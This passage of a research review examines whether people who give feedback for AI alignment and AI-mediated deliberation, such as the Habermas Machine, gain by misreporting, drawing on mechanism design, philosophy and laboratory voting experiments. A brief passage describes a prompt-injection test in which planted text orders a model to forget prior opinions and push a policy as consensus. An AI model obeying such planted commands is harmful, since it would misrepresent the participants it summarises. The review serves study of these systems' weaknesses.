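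Sun and colleagues tested the payments with versions of the language model Llama 2, using reward models for qualities such as harmlessness and humour in place of people. Without payments, a group gained by inflating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but sincere reports did best in every case once payments were added.

The method assumes that groups want good outputs and low bills. That fits business customers, but the developer pays hired labelers, who may never use the model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends such charges to people who compare outcomes without stating how much they value each one, but it studies resource allocation, where participants have an obvious personal stake.

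### Rewarding accurate labelers with influence

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) propose a way to discourage misreporting without monetary incentives. In each round, labelers report how likely one answer is to be better than another. The developer later observes which answer customers preferred and multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × (mean squared error), where α sets the size of the penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%, so they expect exaggerating to reduce their influence more than reporting truthfully would.

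This proves that sincerity is best for labelers whose only goal is to maximize their weight over time. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour might answer sincerely for months, then lie about the one issue they care about once their answers carry more weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the more realistic assumption that labelers care about the resulting model.

The method also requires a correct answer that the developer can check later. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), this answer comes from sources such as road sensors, which can confirm whether a route was congested. According to the paper, ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such checks. There is also no comparable way to confirm how a chatbot should talk about religion.

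Other ways of weighting labelers can encourage lying. In an example from the 2026 paper, workers get full weight if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), half weight if it is within 0.5 and none otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% but 0.6 from reporting 80%. Some common methods estimate workers' reliability from how well they agree with one another, which rewards people for siding with the majority. If used for questions about norms, these methods would encourage labelers to hide minority views.

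### Whether labelers have a motive

Much of the research on paid annotators assumes that they want money for little effort. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models labelers who decide how hard to work and whether to be truthful. The three propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but so far only "hope to prove" that it has the properties they want. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends monitoring whether annotators' choices are consistent with one another and paying bonuses based on the results. Such checks can catch careless work, but a labeler who always favoured bullet points would pass them easily.

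There is some evidence that hired workers lie for money. According to Hao and Duan, earlier research found that many workers on Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their demographics or the devices they owned, to get access to better-paid tasks. These workers misreported deliberately, but they were not trying to change a model's behaviour.

The argument that some labelers are politically motivated rests mainly on theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might promote narratives they favour, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives alongside inattention and strategy, but neither describes a real case. An and Du treat annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, citing the theoretical result about Borda counts. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Wojtowicz and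 colleagues wrote that misreporting is not a major problem for current chatbots but will probably matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They left this assessment out of a later version.

Labels alone would rarely show whether labelers are misreporting strategically, because sincere answers also change with what people know. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which a single video of an AI agent's behavior significantly shifted labelers' stated preferences. Labelers who answer differently after learning how a model works may be trying to influence it, or they may have a better idea of what it can do.

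Hired labelers may lose work if their answers look wrong, and they probably have less motive to influence policy than members of the public, some of whom join a consultation because they care about the result. People who rate a chatbot's answers while using it fall in between, because they have a stake in how it behaves but usually can't tell what a rating will change.

The available remedies therefore fit the problem poorly. Bonuses and reliability checks suit hired labelers, who are mainly tempted to save effort. The pessimistic median is designed for people who care about the final model, but participants in a consultation rarely make enough comparisons for its guarantees to be useful.

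## Strategic statements to systems that simulate agreement

The Habermas Machine and similar systems draft group statements from opinions that people write in their own words. People writing free text can misreport in more ways than people comparing outputs, because they can invent reasons and experiences as well as preferences. However, the effect of a false report is also harder for them to predict.

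### The Habermas Machine

In ordinary discussions, some people strategically adopt extreme views to gain influence, as Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They tested the Habermas Machine as a mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A round has seven steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
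2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and another Schulze vote picks one.
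6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts revised statements and selects among them in the same way, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants say whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

Participants could benefit from overstating their opinions at step 2. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The initial group statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. If drafts tend to be close to the average opinion, participants have the same incentive to exaggerate as under plain averaging. Suppose five people's views lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.32. If the last person writes as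 though their view were 1, the average rises to 0.40.

The vote among the candidates limits the damage, but how much depends on how varied the drafts are. If people prefer statements closer to their own view, the candidate nearest to the middle person's view, here 0.3, beats every other candidate in a majority vote. The Schulze method always elects such a candidate, and the exaggeration does not change who the middle person is. If the drafts range up to 0.15 either side of the average, the winner lies at 0.3 with or without the lie, but if they range only 0.02 either side, the lie moves the winner from 0.30 to 0.38. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the original system's only measure to ensure variety was to avoid proposing the same statement twice.

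The 2026 paper also explains why the system uses rankings. An earlier version predicted how strongly each person would approve of each candidate and scored the candidates accordingly. One of its formulas weighted everyone equally, and another counted only the most dissatisfied participant. Such formulas may favour people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option, whereas a ranking does not record the strength of a preference.

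Participants can still gain by ranking insincerely at step 5. Suppose five people rank three statements:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 1 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

Statement A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins. If the voter who ranks them B, A, C submits B, C, A instead, C beats A three to two. A still beats B three to two, and B beats C four to one, so no statement beats both others. The Schulze method then compares chains of majority wins and scores each by its weakest link. A beats B directly with three votes. The chain from B to A runs through C, and its weakest link also has three votes. A and B therefore tie, and if a coin toss decides, the voter gets their favourite, B, half the time and A otherwise.

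The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that such opportunities exist. But participants do not see one another's opinions, so they would have to guess the other rankings from the statements they are shown. Manipulating the simulated vote at step 4 is even harder, because the participant would have to write an opinion that leads the reward model to predict the false ranking.

Participants could gain by withholding agreement at step 6. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, about a quarter more than the minority's share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority. If critiques get extra weight, even a satisfied participant has a reason to complain. But the other participants can reject the result at step 7, so a complaint that makes the statement worse for most of them would probably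 fail. In the experiments, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time, which suggests that most critiques improved the text.

Extra protection for minorities can create a similar incentive. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes letting participants challenge clauses that misrepresent them, with a higher limit for people from underrepresented opinion clusters. Under the proposed formula, someone in a cluster with a 10% share gets 4.8 challenges per round, compared with 3.8 for someone in a cluster with a 60% share. A participant from the larger cluster would therefore gain one challenge per round by writing like a member of the smaller one. Zaghouani also proposes measuring a contribution's influence by regenerating the statement without it. An organiser could use this to see which opinions changed the text, but not whether they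 were sincere.

Larger groups would dilute each person's influence but could help blocs. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in clusters of ten tables. If every level followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random would make this very hard for a bloc to arrange.

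### Generative social choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, look for several statements that together represent a population, instead of one that everybody accepts. To choose k statements for n people, their process finds the statement that n/k people can all rate most highly, removes those people, and repeats with the rest until it has k statements. In a trial on abortion policy, the process turned the views of 100 US residents into five statements. Of another 100 residents, 84 said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

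The process guarantees that if at least n/k people would all rate some statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least that highly. The proof assumes that a language model can report exactly how much each person likes any statement. If someone's text misleads the model, the guarantee applies to the preferences they invented.

Because people leave the pool once the process has matched them to a statement, hiding agreement can pay. Suppose four people would rate three possible statements from 0 to 6 as follows, and the process must choose two:

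| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cem | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dee | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone writes sincerely, the process picks X for Ana and Ben, then Z for Cem and Dee. If Ana instead writes as though she would rate X at 0, the process picks X for Ben and Cem, then Y for Ana and Dee. Ana gets a statement she rates 6 instead of 5, while Cem's rating of his statement falls from 5 to 4 and Dee's falls from 3 to 2.

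The example shows that the process isn't strategyproof even if the model interprets every text as its writer intends. Research on electing committees suggests that a different proportional rule would not solve the problem. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey, reports that all the proportional rules it considers can be manipulated, and credits the first general impossibility proof to Peters. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) finds a similar conflict when people vote for parties. It also considers a weaker requirement, that voters with no representative can't gain by lying. These results concern yes-or-no votes on fixed lists, so they don't necessarily apply to every system that writes new statements.

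Fish and colleagues are more concerned about errors and malicious input to the language model. For important decisions, they suggest a final vote on both the generated statements and participants' own. The organiser would adopt the generated list only if no participant's statement showed that the list had neglected a large enough group. This would catch the model's errors about people's views, but people could also misreport in the final vote. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, shows how the guarantee weakens when predictions are inaccurate. The unavoidable loss includes twice the largest error in the predicted ratings, and a participant who successfully misreports can make that error very large.

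### AI representatives

A participant can also delegate the whole process to an AI agent. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for individuals in the kind of deliberation that the Habermas Machine runs. They count a model as a good representative if the group's outcome is worth as much, on average, as it would have been with the person taking part. Because this standard compares the model with what the person does rather than what they believe, a faithful representative of someone who exaggerates would exaggerate too.

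*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which such agents deliberate. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. It then joins deliberations on its own, writes an opinion in each, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

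Users need to misreport only once, in the interview, to affect every later deliberation that draws on the same memory. A weekly email shows users an action that may misrepresent them, but the software judges this by comparing the action with the stored memory, so it would not detect a lie in the memory itself. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site had ever revised one. A lie left in the memory can also hurt the user, because the agent may repeat it in a deliberation where it works against them.

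Users can misreport more precisely by editing the agent's rankings. They can do this at any time, and the site recalculates the winner immediately, so they can try different false rankings and see which one helps. Participants in most AI training can't do this. Users may also connect an agent they run themselves, which they could instruct to rank strategically.

However, agents may convey a false briefing only weakly. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the specific topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. If an agent's writing reflects the underlying model more than it reflects the user, the user's exaggerations will have less effect, but so will their sincere views.

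### What researchers have tested

Mathematical proofs establish that people can sometimes gain by submitting false rankings in a Schulze vote or by hiding agreement in generative social choice. Three other claims are inferred from how the systems work: that exaggerated opinions shift the Habermas Machine's drafts, that insincere critiques gain extra weight, and that false briefings persist. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people misreport their views to one of these systems and measured whether they gained.

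The closest test, in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), is of a different attack. The planted text contains commands to the model, such as to forget all previous opinions and promote a particular policy as the consensus. A filter that removed such commands would not remove an ordinary opinion that the writer doesn't hold.

The existing results also come from people with little reason to lie. Participants in the 2024 experiments were paid to discuss national policies that their statements could not change. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They suggest some participants might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, and call for deliberate attempts to manipulate it.

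Keeping the stakes low would weaken the motive to misreport. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, for reasons unrelated to misreporting, that systems that simulate agreement should help groups understand themselves and should not make binding decisions. Under that restriction, however, participants' sincere opinions would also have less influence.

### Comparing complaints

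Contractualist philosophers judge a moral principle by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Deciding whether a rejection is reasonable involves comparing the burden a principle places on one person with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. These burdens are compared one person at a time, so many small burdens don't add up to outweigh a large one.

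If an organiser applied this test to people's own reports, exaggeration could be very effective. Suppose a chatbot can either describe medical conditions bluntly or just tell people to see a doctor. Blunt descriptions place a burden of 3 out of 10 on one anxious user, while referrals place a burden of 4 on each of 999 others. If everyone reports honestly, the organiser chooses blunt descriptions because their largest burden is smaller. If the anxious user reports a burden of 5 instead, the organiser chooses referrals, and 999 people bear a burden of 4 to spare one person a burden of 3.

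Here a single report can decide the outcome however large the group, whereas one report among 1,000 barely moves an average. If the others exaggerate in response, everyone ends up reporting 10 and the organiser can't tell from the reports who bears the larger burden.

Scanlon's theory does not recommend this procedure, because it judges principles by what people could reasonably reject, not by what they say they reject. An invented burden gives nobody a reasonable objection. The relevant reasons are also general ones, which anyone in a certain position would have. In an earlier article, *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help with getting food would be, even though he wants the monument more.

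An organiser who follows this approach can ask about circumstances instead of feelings and check the answers. For example, the organiser could investigate a claim that a chatbot's refusals keep rural patients from getting medical information. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, so the organiser would have to add this step. Checking also works poorly for claims of distress or religious offence, and people who want to exaggerate could focus on those.

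Another reply is that justifying oneself to others requires sincerity. Scanlon grounds morality in the wish to be able to justify oneself to other people, and someone who wins by inventing a burden cannot do that honestly. Habermas, as Zaghouani summarises him, similarly distinguishes communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, from strategic manipulation. On his account, valid norms are those that everyone affected could agree to in rational discussion.

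These arguments show why misreporting is wrong, but they don't remove the incentive to do it, so they help only if participants accept them and act on them. The Habermas Machine may make that less likely, because participants write in private and never have to defend a claim to the people it would burden. But privacy may also make people more willing to admit an unpopular view.

### The veil of ignorance

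In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about society but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. This removes the motive to misreport, because they cannot tailor principles to their own advantage and have no private interests to misrepresent.

A developer might try to simulate agreement behind a veil of ignorance by prompting a language model to choose principles as though it could turn out to be any one of the participants. The model would still need information about how each principle affects each participant. If the participants supply that information, they can gain by exaggerating their burdens, because they know their own positions.

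The effect of a lie would depend on how the model chooses. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off. If a model did this using people's own reports, anyone could gain influence by appearing worst off. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average welfare. A model that did this would give each person less influence, but would bring back the incentives to misreport that plain averaging creates.

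Rawls measures people's positions by what he calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by how satisfied they say they are. Exaggeration is harder because other people can largely observe these goods. But many disputes about chatbots concern things the list omits, such as whether a joke is cruel.

A developer can also ask real people about cases in which they have no stake. Someone who doesn't write fiction could judge how freely a chatbot should help novelists with violent scenes. This removes a self-interested motive to misreport, although people often care how a chatbot treats strangers. It also excludes the people who know the burdens best. As a compromise, the people affected could describe their burdens, and people without a stake could weigh them. Those affected could still exaggerate, but they would have to convince people who could question them and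 compare their accounts.

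## Laboratory experiments on voting under means, medians and Borda counts

Economists have measured how often people misreport under rules much simpler than the Habermas Machine. In a typical experiment, researchers assign each participant an ideal outcome and pay them more the closer the group's result comes to it. Because they know what each person wants, they can recognise every insincere vote, which organisers of real consultations can rarely do.

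### Exaggeration under an average

In the experiment by Louis and colleagues, 135 students at the University of Cyprus voted in groups of five whose members changed every round. Each group chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student had an ideal number, visible to the whole group, and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the result. A third of the students voted under the plain mean, a third under a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest votes, and a third under the median. Sessions lasted 80 rounds, except one that lasted 76.

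Students could easily find a profitable lie. For 20 to 25 seconds, they could keep changing their votes while seeing everyone else's votes, the current result and what each person would earn from it.

| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to equilibrium prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Result to outcome of sincere votes | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
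| Result to the group's median ideal number | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Vote to the voter's own ideal number | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale, and the results were closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the outcome of sincere voting. A statistical model that combined the two predictions gave the equilibrium a weight of 77% and sincere voting 23%. Under the median, the two predictions are the same. Louis and colleagues chose ideal numbers for which the rules should produce different results, so randomly formed groups would show smaller differences between the rules.

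The students exaggerated for very little money. When the outcome was the mean of five votes, the average vote was about 20 points from the voter's ideal. Moving one vote by 20 points moves the mean by 4 points, which was worth five cents, and only if the round was one of the ten that counted for payment.

Trimming barely reduced exaggeration. Votes were on average less than a point closer to the voters' ideals than under the plain mean, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on a voter's place in the group. The average distance between vote and ideal fell significantly for the middle voter, from 16.98 to 14.27 points, and for the two outermost voters, from 18.68 to 16.79. The other two voters showed no significant change. In the published version, Louis and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra sincerity is too small to cancel the predicted effects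 of trimming on efficiency and inequality.

Exaggeration was also common in larger groups, though less uniform than theory predicts. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (2018), De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues had 168 students in Milan vote in groups of 21 on a number from 0 to 20, with the mean as the result. In equilibrium, everyone votes 0 if their position is below 10, and votes 20 if it is above 10. About 44% of votes matched this prediction exactly, and about 9% were sincere. These figures leave out people at 0, 10 and 20, whose sincere vote is also their best one. If votes within one point count as matches, the shares rise to about 49% and 15%, but more than a third of votes still fit neither pattern. In the early rounds, some students who expected the others to average 10 voted for 10 themselves, or for the end of the scale further from their own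 position.

Puppe and Rollmann found even less sincerity when 120 students in Karlsruhe divided a budget among three projects in groups of five. Under the mean, about 6% of votes were sincere, 36% matched the main equilibrium exactly and 49% came within 10% of it. None of the 288 group decisions under the mean matched what sincere votes would have produced. Puppe and Rollmann describe their results as in line with an earlier experiment on a single quantity, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011).

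### How hard the lie is to find

People exaggerated much less when the best false vote was not obvious. In three of the four sets of preferences that Puppe and Rollmann used, almost everyone's best vote was to give the whole budget to the project they most wanted to fund. In the fourth set, two of the five voters had a better option. One of them wanted to give the projects 30, 15 and 55, while the equilibrium result was 20, 20 and 60. Their best vote was to give everything to the first project, the only one that got less than they wanted, even though they wanted to spend the most on the third.

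Only 11% of votes in this set matched the equilibrium, but 28% were the best response to the previous round's result. Some students who did not work out the equilibrium therefore still misreported effectively by reacting to that result.

As described earlier, voters can manipulate the median rule when the medians of several budget items are scaled to fit the total. In two of the four sets of preferences, one voter could get exactly their ideal budget by submitting a particular false proposal if the others voted sincerely. This was the most complicated lie, and none of the students in that position used it, even when they could see everyone's preferences.

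In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, when students knew how positions were distributed, 58% of votes by people within three points of either end were fully strategic, compared with 23% of votes by people one or two points from the middle. Yet the people near the middle had more to gain. If the others average 10, someone at 9 lowers the result by 0.43 points by voting 0 instead of 9, while someone at 2 lowers it by only 0.10 by voting 0 instead of 2. But someone at 2 can be almost certain that the average will be too high for them. Someone at 9 has less certainty and has to vote much further from their own position.

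Training probably makes people vote more strategically as well, since students who had taken a course in game theory voted strategically more often. Most participants in this experiment studied economics, so a sample of the general public might exaggerate less.

### What people know about the others

Submitting a false ballot under the Borda count is much riskier than exaggerating a number under a mean. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran an experiment in Bonn with 144 participants in committees of three. Each voter assigned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. In every committee, one voter knew the preferences of the other two, who knew only their own.

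The informed voter preferred A to B, B to C and C to D. If the other two voted sincerely, the possible scores included:

| Informed voter's ballot, best first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: A, B, C, D | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Trying to make A win: A, D, C, B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Protecting B: B, A, C, D | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The second ballot would make A win instead of B, and the informed voter would earn an extra €1.50. But A would lead by only one point, so if another voter made a mistake or voted insincerely, C could win, and the informed voter would earn €1.80 less than if B had won.

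Few people took this risk. In the two versions of the experiment in which everyone voted at the same time, 11% and 17% of informed voters cast a ballot that would have made A win. In each version, 47% put B first. These voters were also misreporting, but to protect an acceptable result rather than to get the best one. One explained that they wanted to avoid getting their third or fourth choice.

In two other versions, the informed voter saw the other two ballots before voting. When a false ballot could improve the result, 50% of informed voters in one version and 52% in the other cast one, and the protective ballots largely disappeared. Knowing how others had voted was therefore much more useful than knowing what they preferred.

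Changing the payoffs so that A or B gave all three voters equal earnings made no significant difference, which suggests that concern for equality was not why people refrained from manipulating. Kube and Puppe regard 50% as an upper limit on manipulation in practice, because real elections are more complicated. Their conclusion seems too confident, because nobody in the experiment could improve with practice. Each person played the informed role only once and learned the results only at the end.

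Under a mean, people need much less information to vote strategically. De Sinopoli and colleagues told half of their students exactly how positions were distributed, and the other half only that positions were drawn at random from 0 to 20. In both halves, 44% of votes were fully strategic. Even the less informed students could guess that the others would average about 10, which was enough for most of them to know which way to exaggerate.

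Puppe and Rollmann found more equilibrium votes under the mean when students knew everyone's preferences. But the rounds with this information always came after five rounds without it, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### Practice and feedback

Repetition had a large effect when people could see the results. In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, students first played five rounds without learning the outcome. They then played three blocks of five rounds in which they saw each result and kept the same position throughout a block. Among students who did not know the others' exact positions, the share of fully strategic votes developed as follows:

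| | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First block with feedback | 30% | 51% |
| Second block with feedback | 39% | 60% |
| Third block with feedback | 46% | 58% |

In the opening rounds without feedback, the share was about 27% and did not grow. Practice therefore helped only when students could see the results of their votes.

The share also fell each time these students received a new position. They seem to have learned partly which vote worked from a particular position and only partly the general principle of exaggerating. Strategic votes were slightly less common in a final block, where positions changed every round, than in the block before, although the evidence for the difference is weak.

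In the budget experiment, the share of sincere votes under the mean also fell, from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

Someone who answers an AI consultation once and never learns how the answer affected the model is most like the students in the rounds without feedback. The overall figure of 44% is therefore probably too high for a first consultation. It may be more relevant to people who take part repeatedly and see the results, such as regular users of a deliberation website.

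### Insincere votes under the median

Voting sincerely is a best strategy under the median, but most people still did not do it. When De Sinopoli and colleagues repeated their experiment with the median and 84 new students, 19.6% of votes were exactly sincere, about twice the share under the mean. The share did not rise with experience. In the budget experiment, the share of sincere votes under the scaled median was 19%.

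Many of these insincere votes did no harm. In the budget experiment, about 60% of votes under the scaled median were best responses to sincere votes by everyone else, but only a third of those best responses were sincere.

People voted more sincerely when their vote mattered. Among students who could see everyone's preferences, those whose vote could decide the result were sincere 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. The Cyprus experiment shows the difference more clearly. Under the median, the person with the middle ideal number voted an average of 2.78 points away from it, while the two outermost people in each group voted an average of 18.60 points from theirs, almost exactly as far as under the plain mean.

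Some of this insincerity was not strategic. In the Borda experiment, about a quarter of the voters who knew only their own preferences submitted a false ranking, although they had no way to tell which lie would help. To test whether these voters were trying to block manipulation by an informed voter, Kube and Puppe recruited another 96 people and made it clear that nobody had extra information. The share of sincere votes hardly changed. Answers to a questionnaire suggested instead that people who come to take part in an experiment want to do more than state their preferences. In the budget experiment, some students said they had "tried to irritate the others".

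Under the scaled median, insincere votes can still change the result if enough people cast them. In 24% of rounds where voters knew everyone's preferences, groups reached exactly the decision sincere votes would have produced, compared with 7% of rounds where they did not. The rule nevertheless worked better than the mean, with average payoffs of 39 units per round instead of 33. When preferences were known, 89% of decisions were Pareto-optimal, compared with 65% under the mean.

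These findings weaken one advantage of strategyproof rules for a norm proxy. In theory, replacing a mean with a median lets a developer learn what each participant really wants. In the Cyprus experiment, the median rule almost always produced the right number for the group, but the outermost people's votes were no closer to their true ideals than under the mean. A developer could have used the group result fairly safely, but a model trained on the individual votes would have learned many false preferences, mostly for the people with the most unusual views.

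### From assigned numbers to real opinions

The participants in these experiments were not lying in the usual sense. De Sinopoli and colleagues did not mention voting in their instructions and only asked students to choose a number, so someone at position 7 who chose 0 was not making a false statement about what they believed. The high rates of exaggeration therefore show that many people can find a profitable vote when nothing discourages them from using it, but not how many would misstate a moral view.

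Women voted strategically less often than men in that experiment, and De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that women may be more reluctant to lie. If reluctance to lie affects even the choice of a number, it should matter more when people explain in their own words how an AI ought to treat someone in distress. But people may also feel more justified in exaggerating about something they care about deeply than about a number a computer gave them.

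The groups were also small. In a group of five, one vote can move the mean 200 times as far as in a consultation with 1,000 people. The students in Cyprus exaggerated for a few cents, which suggests that small gains can be enough to motivate misreporting. But none of the experiments tested gains as small as those in a large consultation, and none involved a trained model, whose response to a false report is much harder to predict than a change in an average.

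The closest comparison with real opinions is a field experiment. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students at their university divide real money between a student bicycle workshop and a campus garden, using either the mean or the median. They expected more people to vote under the mean, where every vote changes the result, but found no significant difference in turnout. They also report that strategic behaviour was much less common than laboratory experiments would suggest.

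This was a single experiment with two popular local projects, and few students may have felt strongly enough about the garden to vote against the bicycle workshop. People might have more reason to exaggerate when they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion or abortion.

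## Experiments on people told that an algorithm learns from them

The students in the voting experiments knew the formula that turned their numbers into a result, but people who train an AI usually know only that it will learn something from what they do. Researchers have used a bargaining game and a music player to test whether knowing this changes how people behave.

### Giving up money to train an AI

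In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked people recruited online to respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The control group heard nothing about training.

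People who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the study defines as $3 or less. A second experiment added a group whose AI would play only against other participants. The paper plots acceptance rates on charts and gives test statistics in the text. Converted into standard deviations, the statistics imply roughly these differences from the control group:

| Group | People in group / control group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers | Drop in acceptance of fair offers |
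|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI they would face themselves | 110 / 103 | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Second experiment, AI they would face themselves | 127 / 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, AI only others would face | 107 / 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

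The first experiment alone could not show that people cared about fairness, because training the AI might have earned participants more than it cost them. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up five cents on average if each amount came up equally often. In the later session the rate rose to 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could be worth an extra 45 cents. The second experiment removed this benefit for one group, which still rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to face the AI themselves.

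The small stakes limit what the result shows about people's willingness to make sacrifices. Treiman and colleagues note that people in other experiments accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake. But people usually give up nothing by giving a sincere-looking answer in a public consultation, so the small stakes do not make the finding irrelevant to norm proxies.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

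The team also tested two other explanations. One was that people might behave more fairly because they feel watched, so in one experiment the researchers removed the webcam icon. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. Because they still knew that researchers would see their choices, removing the icon could reduce the feeling of being watched but not eliminate it.

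According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the results were very similar in a version where nobody in the study would face the trained AI. This counts against another possible explanation, that people trained the AI fairly in the hope that other participants would do the same for them.

### When the training stopped

In the 2024 study, participants returned two or three days later to play again. The researchers told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected unfair offers at the higher rate. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

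These people could no longer influence the AI, so a wish to influence it can't explain why they kept rejecting offers. The first session might have started a habit, as the researchers believe, or led people to think about fairness and adopt a stricter standard. Some may simply have wanted to be consistent.

This persistence can hide misreports from a developer who looks for them by comparing the same people's answers when they affect a model and when they don't. If the round that affects the model comes first, it can change the answers in the second round and hide the difference. A developer would do better to run the other round first, or to use separate groups.

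The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, so the experiments don't establish what participants were thinking. Kool told WashU that they may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical. The setting might only have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gave people a financial reason to accept low offers rather than reject them. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. The AI would later respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from others. Participants who expected to make those proposals would earn the most by accepting low offers during training, because they would collect the money immediately and could later keep most of the pot once the AI had learned to accept little.

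Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues think this suggests that people relied on intuition instead of working out what would earn them the most. The rejections are evidence against the idea that people who train an AI mostly try to profit from it. But participants may still have been thinking about the AI, since someone who believes an AI should refuse unfair treatment would also reject low offers.

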